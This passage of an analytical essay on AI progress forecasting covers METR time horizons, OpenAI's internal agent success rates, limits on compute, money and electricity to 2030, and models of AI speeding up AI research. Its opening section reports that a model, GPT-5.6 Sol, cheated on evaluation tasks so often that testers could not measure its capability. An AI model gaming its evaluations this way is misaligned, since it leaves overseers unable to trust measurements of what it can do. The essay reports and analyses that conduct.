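| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or 19 months of progress at 129 days per doubling. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that, by the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. It was far ahead of both if cheating counts as success.

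The standard rule underestimates a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly, while the lenient rule overestimates a model that cheats because it cannot solve the task. METR also tried discarding the attempts, but this left it with no data on several of the long tasks that carried the most information.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, and based this partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. That seems a reasonable judgement about one model. But if METR uses the trend to interpret a measurement, that measurement isn't independent evidence that the trend has continued.

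Cheating could distort the slope too. METR thinks the prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat. If newer models cheat more, measured progress will look slower than actual progress when METR marks them down for it, and faster when METR misses it.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026 adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was still doubling, about every 3.6 months, but Kinniment and colleagues say these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

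A working week is about 40 hours, and that horizon is presumably measured at 50% success. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, about five months after METR tested Mythos Preview. At 129 days per doubling, a steady trend would take 5.6 months to go from 16 to 40 hours, and an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours would take 7.7 months. The steady trend fits better, but the two-month difference is too small to rule out the S-curve, especially because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

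The broader index shows no slowdown either. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's own figure, measured since late 2024, is 14 points a year.

The update also includes work that a computer can't mark, and models did worse on it. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI and had its researchers score the designs. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

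Models have improved even at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. The two ratings do show that judgement has improved as well as programming, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many doublings separate "clearly below" from "borderline above". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

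Researchers can still score an open-ended task by measuring how much the result improves instead of whether it passes. METR tried this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

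METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, on each further 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage.

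These models had therefore begun to compete with people on a real research problem, but only at small budgets. METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contestants and AI-generated guesses about the effort behind each improvement. The test was also unusually hard, for people as well as for AI, because it started from a program that experts had already improved dozens of times.

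### From test tasks to real work

Even if the horizon has doubled every four months, the measurements could exaggerate what AI can do in an office. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer marks every task, so few call for value judgements. None requires an agent to work with or compete against other agents. Few require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences.

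Witkin is right to warn against reading a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days' work in any job. But agents improved at a similar rate on METR's messier tasks, even though they did worse on them, so Witkin's "almost nothing" goes too far. However, a computer could mark all of those messier tasks.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects mainly to the 50% success rate. METR's tasks may no longer be hard enough to measure Mythos Preview at 50%, but the model would have plenty of room to improve at 80%, and still more at 95%. Under METR's formula, its horizons of 16 hours at 50% and about three hours at 80% imply roughly half an hour at 95% and four minutes at 99%.

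These last two figures are extrapolations, and a few faulty tasks could change them a lot. The comparison is also stricter for AI than for people, because METR times only the people who succeed. Still, the half-hour figure may matter much more than the 16-hour one for a job in which mistakes are serious and hard to catch.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete tasks on their own in OpenAI researchers' everyday work, which is a more direct test than any benchmark. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

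Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work, so a single time horizon for AI research would average over large differences. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them, and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models. Between August and October, they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

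OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. According to an earlier OpenAI report of the same name, from September, an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and the charts exclude tasks whose outcome is uncertain. The human times are also estimates. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

The mix of tasks also changes as agents improve. Success rates will understate progress if researchers hand over harder work within each group, and overstate it if they learn which tasks agents do well and do the rest themselves. iXBT notes OpenAI's warning that its results reflect changes in what people delegate as well as better models.

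### Naam's 133-fold gap

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these results with extrapolations of METR's trend. He estimates from ECI scores that the best AI would have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon he derives from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one he derives from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (about nine minutes).

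METR's formula gives a rough check on the 12-minute figure. If tasks of two to four hours are counted as 2.8 hours and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours, two success rates are enough to determine the horizon h and the steepness β.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
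| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October is close to Naam's, so his reading of OpenAI's data seems reasonable. But the 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, though the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

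The 26.7-hour figure is the less reliable of the two being compared. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in the spring. At 129 days per doubling, that would have grown to about seven hours by September. METR's November result, a 50% horizon of 40 hours, implies a similar 80% horizon of seven to ten hours if 80% horizons are still a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% ones. Using seven hours instead of 26.7 lowers the ratio to Naam's figure for OpenAI from 133 to 35.

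Naam also compares each company's horizon with the METR-style estimate for the same model, rather than for the best model available. Those estimates are 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate, where the 40 hours from METR's update is about 18 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October results imply.

A gap of 18 to 41 times is still large. It means an agent with a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks completes only about half of the two-hour tasks OpenAI's researchers give it.

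### Three replies to Naam

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be the wrong measure for his comparison. It probably is, because converting ECI scores into hours assumes that the two scales keep the same relation for models beyond the range METR can measure. Lewis warns that each measure is related to capability but not identical to it, so converting one into the other can combine the distortions of both. Using METR's own horizons avoids the conversion, but only reduces the gap to about 35 times.

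Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's study inside the company found three unreleased models better than any public one. Anthropic has not published success rates as detailed as OpenAI's, so its agents may do much better on everyday research. That could explain why the best model's estimated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal one, but not the 33-fold gap, because both figures in that comparison are for the same OpenAI model.

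The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR generally uses tasks that somebody has completed, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that cannot work or to use data that no longer exists. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 80%. Leaving those tasks out would raise October's success rates to 57.5% and 44%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 44 minutes. Seven hours is still almost ten times that. A fifth is an invented figure, but the calculation shows that impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap without explaining all of it.

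Human time may also mean different things in the two sources. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project. In its earlier experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a 44-minute task would take an outsider about 4 to 13 hours, a range that includes the 7 hours expected from METR's trend.

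So the two sets of results may not conflict. But that would not make AI any more useful to OpenAI, whose researchers already know their projects. An AI system that matches a newcomer on a day-long task may still be slower or less reliable than an insider on a half-hour task. Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on how quickly it can learn what the insider knows.

### A constant gap or a growing one

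A constant gap would delay when AI reaches a given horizon on real work, but it would not change the slope. The delay is the base-2 logarithm of the gap multiplied by the doubling time. At 129 days per doubling, an 18-fold gap adds about 18 months, a 35-fold gap adds 22 months, and a 133-fold gap adds 30 months. Forecasters who took their required horizon from real jobs and their present horizon from METR would need to add this delay to their dates.

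Naam thinks the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. In the rough calculation above, the 80% horizon also grows slowly, from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. If this is right, agents now sometimes succeed at longer tasks but are almost as unreliable as before on short ones.

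The 50% horizon, by contrast, grew 2.6-fold over the same seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's trend would predict 3.1-fold growth. The difference is small enough that measurement error or changes in what researchers delegate could explain it, and growth at this rate is far from a plateau. OpenAI's data therefore support Naam's claim that AI is much less capable at real research than METR's horizons suggest. They support his claim of slower growth only at the higher success rate, where the estimates are least reliable.

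## Whether compute, money and power can keep growing to 2030

All the trends described so far have depended on inputs that also grew exponentially. Each year the leading companies have used several times more computing power than the year before, and they have kept hiring researchers. In the essay that sets out Todd's four drivers, 80,000 Hours argues that this growth cannot continue much beyond 2030, and that by then either AI will be capable enough to sustain its own progress or progress will slow.

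Todd argues that AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. The world's computing power for AI roughly triples every year, and better algorithms come from a growing research workforce with more chips for its experiments. Todd expects both to keep growing at about their present rates until at least 2028. After that, chip factories, power stations and trained researchers will probably become too hard to add at the same pace. AI could remove these limits by earning enough to pay for far more factories, or by doing research that would otherwise need people. If it does neither, progress will slow gradually. Todd expects it to become clear between 2028 and 2032 which of these will happen.

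If this is right, the yearly chance of AGI arriving is highest while the inputs are growing fastest, and it falls once they slow. Assuming no major pause, Todd very roughly gives a 40% chance to AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a later arrival before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

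Forecasts of the limits have become more specific. In 2024 Epoch AI published a study of whether scaling could continue through 2030. By 2025 its researchers Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho were arguing that growth would slow because of lead times, the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and having it running. Epoch's 2026 work gives growth rates for most of the inputs.

| Input | Recent growth | First limit | When it might bind |
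|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 4 to 5 times a year, with little data since early 2025 | The leading companies' share of the world's chips | About 2029 to 2030 |
| New AI chips, by computing power | 2.5 times a year | Advanced factories, then the machines inside them | About 2029 |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 70% a year | AI revenue and lenders' confidence | After 2028 |
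| Electricity for AI | 3 times a year at OpenAI | New power stations and grid connections | 2028 to 2030 |
| Training data | No agreed measure | Human-written text, then tasks with checkable answers | 2026 to 2032 for text |
| Researchers | 1.6 to 1.8 times a year at OpenAI | The supply of talented people | Early 2030s |

### Money

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is almost 1% of world output, and it already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Their existing businesses can't keep funding 70% annual growth in this spending, so the money will have to come from AI revenue or lenders.

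Revenue has grown faster than spending so far. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI developers at about $100 billion a year and estimates that it grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026. If it grew slightly more than threefold each year, it would reach $10 trillion around 2030. But revenue is likely to grow that quickly only if AI keeps improving, so this projection isn't independent evidence that AI will keep improving.

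Lenders have been willing to finance data centres before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for it. About $34.5 billion pays for Google-designed chips, which a specially created company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

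Companies other than Anthropic back most of this debt. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support to the data centres. Investors lent $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's promise, but they charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Broadcom and two investment firms now plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity in this way through 2028.

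Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion, so 20 gigawatts could cost as much as $1 trillion. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck and cites a McKinsey projection that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, requiring nearly $7 trillion of investment. Its article introduces a panel of executives from cloud companies, which have to raise this money. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the first limit in the near term, and its evidence is more detailed. Still, one company's borrowing in a boom is weak evidence about 2029, when the sums would be much larger and Broadcom and Google might not want to guarantee them.

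### Chips

The leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they use only part of what it makes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers, models for images, sound and biology, and uses such as ranking social media posts.

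OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch gives an illustration in which the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's stock and these growth rates continue. The two companies would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the industry.

Newer data suggest that this could happen sooner. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year. Companies that still quadruple their computing power every year would then go from 20% of the stock to 80% in about three years instead of five, which is around the end of 2028 if counted from the end of 2025.

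To keep up fourfold growth beyond that point, the whole industry would have to quadruple its output every year. Computing power per dollar rises about 30% a year, so spending would have to roughly triple each year. If it started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would be over $9 trillion in 2029, or about 9% of today's world output. Epoch considers growth of this kind feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

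Factory capacity may limit the growth of compute more than money does. Epoch AI lists three main bottlenecks in making AI chips: the silicon wafers that carry the circuits, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and the fast memory. All three have been in short supply since 2023. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced wafers and controls nearly all of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

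The supply of AI chips grew so quickly partly because TSMC shifted its best production lines from phones to AI. AI already uses about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, according to 80,000 Hours, so shifting the rest can only double the supply once more. Further growth will need new factories with lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines.

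Todd reports an estimate that, from 2029, ASML's maximum output might allow world chip production to grow by only 20% a year. If each chip also gets 30% better every year, total computing power grows by about 56% a year, which he rounds to 50%. This result depends heavily on the 20% figure, and his main source for that is an interview with Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor research firm. The AI Futures Project forecasts something similar.

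The slowdown could be milder for two reasons. First, TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment in the past five years, so it and its suppliers could expand much faster if AI were bringing in trillions of dollars. Expansion would take years, so growth might slow and then pick up once new factories opened. Second, raw computing power understates what a chip can do for AI agents, whose speed depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That helps companies use their models but may not help as much with training.

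### Electricity

The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled every year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 by the end of that year, growth will have slowed to about 2.5-fold a year.

Even at the present level of chip sales, AI would use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028, according to 80,000 Hours, which also cites estimates from 3.5% to 8.4%. A further tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40% or more. The United States would have to build many power stations, and local opposition, regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could delay them.

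High electricity prices alone probably wouldn't stop the construction. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI models, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the present price, and would outbid other users or pay for their own generators. The time it takes to build a power station and connect it is a harder problem.

The capacity of the largest data centre already seems to grow in bursts. Epoch's tracking, which *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reproduces, suggests that no site will have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2, in Tennessee, until the second half of 2027. Epoch expects the record to return to its earlier trend by early 2028, so such a pause need not be the start of a lasting slowdown.

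### Data and researchers

Forecasters once worried most about the supply of human-written text, and the best of it may still run out by 2032. Reinforcement learning has made this less urgent. A developer can ask a model to attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, then keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. 80,000 Hours thinks this method has largely solved the data problem. In one way the new data is better than ordinary text, because it includes all the reasoning and a computer has checked the answer.

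That holds for mathematics and programming. Where answers are harder to check, an AI system can grade the work, but this takes more computing power and the grades are less reliable. Todd himself thinks the strongest case against AGI by 2030 is that AI will master clearly defined tasks but remain poor at long, ill-defined ones, for which there is little training data. A shortage of data could therefore slow progress towards AGI without affecting mathematics scores.

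The research workforce is likely to become a limit later. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At 1.6-fold growth a year, Epoch's estimate for the company, it would have about 45,000 by the end of 2030. It could perhaps hire that many people, but they would not all be as good as the first 3,000, and its competitors would be hiring too. Todd expects workforce growth to continue until the end of the decade and then slow, unless AI can do the work by then.

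### From slower compute to slower progress

Slower growth in computing power holds back AI progress in two ways. Companies train smaller models than they otherwise would, and researchers run fewer experiments, so algorithms improve more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines both effects in a simple model.

Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. The horizon depends on A × C, the effective compute. If it follows a power law, then

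growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. The constant γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Algorithms improve through experiments but get harder to improve as the easy ideas run out. Under a standard economic model of research, their growth then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in experiment compute, λ/β, where λ is the return to extra experiments and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g,

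growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

so the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of compute. If g halves, the doubling time doubles.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so A hardly changes. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. They estimated γ at about 0.45. With an outside estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, the formula implies that the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. This is close to what happened from 2018 to 2025, when OpenAI's compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

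They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. Under that forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on METR's original trend. At 80% success, the same horizon arrives seven years later than on the trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone comes later, so more of the progress towards it has to happen during the slowdown.

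The largest assumption is that computing power, rather than human or AI labour, limits research. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers makes little difference to the result, since halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The model could also be too optimistic, since the largest AI models in the two families fell slightly below the straight line. If that flattening is real, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

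The dates projected by Whitfill and colleagues are already outdated. They started from a doubling time of seven months, but METR's time horizons have since doubled about every four months, without a matching acceleration in compute. This breaks the model's assumption of a constant ratio between the growth rates of compute and time horizons, and shows that something besides the amount of compute can change the pace.

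The idea that growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute may remain useful. Suppose fourfold growth in compute now doubles the horizon every 129 days.

| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Yearly growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 129 days | 7.1 times |
| 3 times | 163 days | 4.7 times |
| 2.5 times | 195 days | 3.7 times |
| 2 times | 258 days | 2.7 times |
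| 1.5 times | 441 days | 1.8 times |

Under the ASML limit, in the last row, progress would be 3.4 times slower than now and about half as fast as in METR's original trend. Most people would probably call that a plateau, even though the horizon would still be growing. Two years of progress at today's pace would take nearly seven years. 80,000 Hours similarly estimates five to seven years if growth in both computing power and the number of researchers slows dramatically, and three to five if only growth in computing power slows.

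The date of the slowdown then matters more than its size. At 129 days per doubling, a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 grows to about 2,600 hours, more than a working year, by the end of 2028. A limit that took effect in 2029 would come too late to prevent that. If compute growth instead fell to 1.5-fold in late 2026, a one-year horizon would not arrive until about 2033. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips for years and those chips would keep improving.

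### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Progress could also slow while compute is still growing quickly, if each increase improves models less than the last. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that this is about to happen to reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the gains since 2024.

Ord starts from two graphs of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times more compute to answer raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times more compute. Later OpenAI models roughly fit this pattern. For example, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement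 learning as o1 and could match it with about a third as many tokens.

Such poor returns didn't matter while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. In November 2025 he expected one or two more tenfold increases before further scaling would greatly increase total training compute.

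Developers can still let models reason for longer, but unlike the one-time cost of training, they pay for that every time somebody uses the model. Ord also regards longer reasoning as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* in February 2026, he predicted a slight slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

The time horizon and the ECI show no slowdown in 2026. Ord had said this could happen, because cost counts for little in METR's tests and scores could keep rising if companies spent more on each task. As his forecast assumed, reinforcement learning took up most of training compute by October 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, so it can now grow only as fast as training compute as a whole. The first real test of his forecast will be in 2027.

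Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer reasoning, but disputes both of Ord's main conclusions. It first objects that his evidence on training is limited to a few points on graphs whose scales OpenAI had removed, although Ord cites a later version that gives relative numbers. Better algorithms can also make the line on such graphs steeper. In one comparison, at much smaller scale than o1, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope in Ord's example would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold.

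Epoch also objects that high costs don't last. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given score fell rapidly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models.

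These savings help most with things AI can already do. Getting past a plateau requires AI to do new things, and the savings could help with that if companies can use them to pay for longer reasoning in their best models. Ord's figures imply that a step as large as a GPT generation takes about 1,000 times more compute per answer. Savings of five- to tenfold a year would pay for one such step every three to four years at constant cost. That would help, but it would probably be too slow to replace the gains from training. The savings might also be smaller for the best models, since Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks but are more brittle elsewhere.

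There may be plenty of room to spend more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that today's best models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what people would charge, and that this share has not risen as horizons have grown. Counting the half of attempts that fail, the cost per success is nearer 6%, which is still cheap. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood attributes much of the rise in cost to models doing longer jobs, just as a person costs more for a week than for a day. If so, the rise in cost is weaker evidence for Ord's view than it looks.

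Low costs per task don't guarantee enough chips for everyone. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that demand will probably soon exceed supply, especially for agents that keep a lot of material in memory as they work. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A shortage would force companies to choose between serving customers and training new models, and could slow research well before 2029.

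### Slowing down on purpose, or by accident

Governments or companies could also stop AI progress before any input runs short. Todd names regulation as one of the biggest reasons progress might be slower than he expects. The effect of a pause would depend on how long it lasted and what it stopped.

At the present pace, a company that stopped all training for two weeks would lose about a tenth of a doubling, leaving its time horizon 7% shorter than it would have been. METR's measurements are far too rough to detect that. If the whole industry stopped for a year, it would lose 2.8 doublings, and the sevenfold difference would be obvious.

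If companies kept buying chips during that year, progress could resume faster than before, as in Gan's model of an agreed pause. A limit on chips would prevent this stockpiling, so progress would resume at the old pace at best.

A war over Taiwan would hurt chip supply more than any rule proposed so far, because it would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. AI companies could keep making progress for a while with the chips they already had. Todd thinks an emergency programme to build factories in the United States could restore supply within a couple of years.

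## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If chips and trained researchers become scarce around 2029, progress can keep its present pace only if AI does more of the research. Better models already help researchers build the next ones, but people disagree about how strong this feedback is. Weak feedback would make progress somewhat faster but still dependent on chips and money. If the feedback were strong enough, progress would keep getting faster even if a company added no more chips or researchers.

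### The condition for a self-sustaining loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback has to be, starting from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when developers need only half the training compute to reach the same capability. Researchers improve A every year by an amount that also depends on how high A already is. Let s be the percentage by which that amount grows when A is 1% higher. Earlier discoveries can help with later ones, which raises s, or use up the easy ideas, which lowers it.

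If s were above 1, a fixed number of researchers would produce faster and faster percentage growth in A. In industries from farming to computer chips, s is well below 1, so steady growth takes more and more research.

AI adds a second path. A higher A makes models more capable, and more capable models help find the next improvements. Suppose a 1% rise in A raises capability by c per cent, and a 1% rise in capability raises the yearly improvement by a per cent. Progress then accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

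s + a × c > 1

If ideas get harder to find, s falls, and if experiments have to wait for compute, a falls. Automating all AI research does not guarantee that the sum stays above 1. A fully automated laboratory could still slow down if new ideas became harder to find fast enough. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain, writing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

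To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as

r × u × k > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The variable k is the number of ECI points that models gain when A grows 2.7-fold (one unit of natural logarithm), which they put at 6.5. The variable u is the proportional rise in research effort from each additional ECI point, and it has to exceed 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research more than 15% more productive.

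There is almost no direct evidence on u. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, which is too little. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only people's productivity, which is one part of research effort. But they expect u to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

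The value of r matters just as much. One estimate cited in the paper has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would double r and lower the threshold to about 7%. The loop would then already be sustaining itself. But at k = 6.5, tenfold better algorithms and fourfold more compute each year should add about 24 ECI points annually, and the actual gain has been about 15. Lowering k to match that gain brings the product to about 0.74, still below 1. A METR note (2026) that shares two authors with the paper calls the paper's calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

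### What a weaker loop can do

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. Call the product r × u × k the strength of the loop, G. Each gain in capability then leads to a further gain G times as large, which leads to another G² times as large, and so on. If outside inputs keep growing at constant rates and G stays the same, the equations imply that progress eventually settles at

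1/(1 − G)

times its pace without feedback. At G = 0.5, progress is twice as fast but does not keep accelerating.

| Evidence on how much AI helps | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Strength of the loop, G | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates | 3% | 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| AI's estimated contribution at Anthropic | 6% | 0.41 | 1.7 times |
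| Anthropic staff's fourfold gain | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Threshold | 15% | 1 | Never settles |

The first row is based on a METR (2026) survey that asked technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work. They reported a 1.3-fold increase for March 2025 and a twofold increase for March 2026. That multiplier rose by about 50% in a year when the ECI gained roughly 15 points. The second row works backwards from a 1.7-fold speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

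Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop was several times too weak to sustain itself. The survey supports him, since a strength of 0.19 is about a fifth of what is needed. Even that figure may be too high, because earlier findings showed that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of those findings.

The evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a stronger loop. The company says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In every economic model Kwa (2026) tried, this increase implies that researchers' output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about code quality is a strong one, because AI can easily write a long program where a short one would do.

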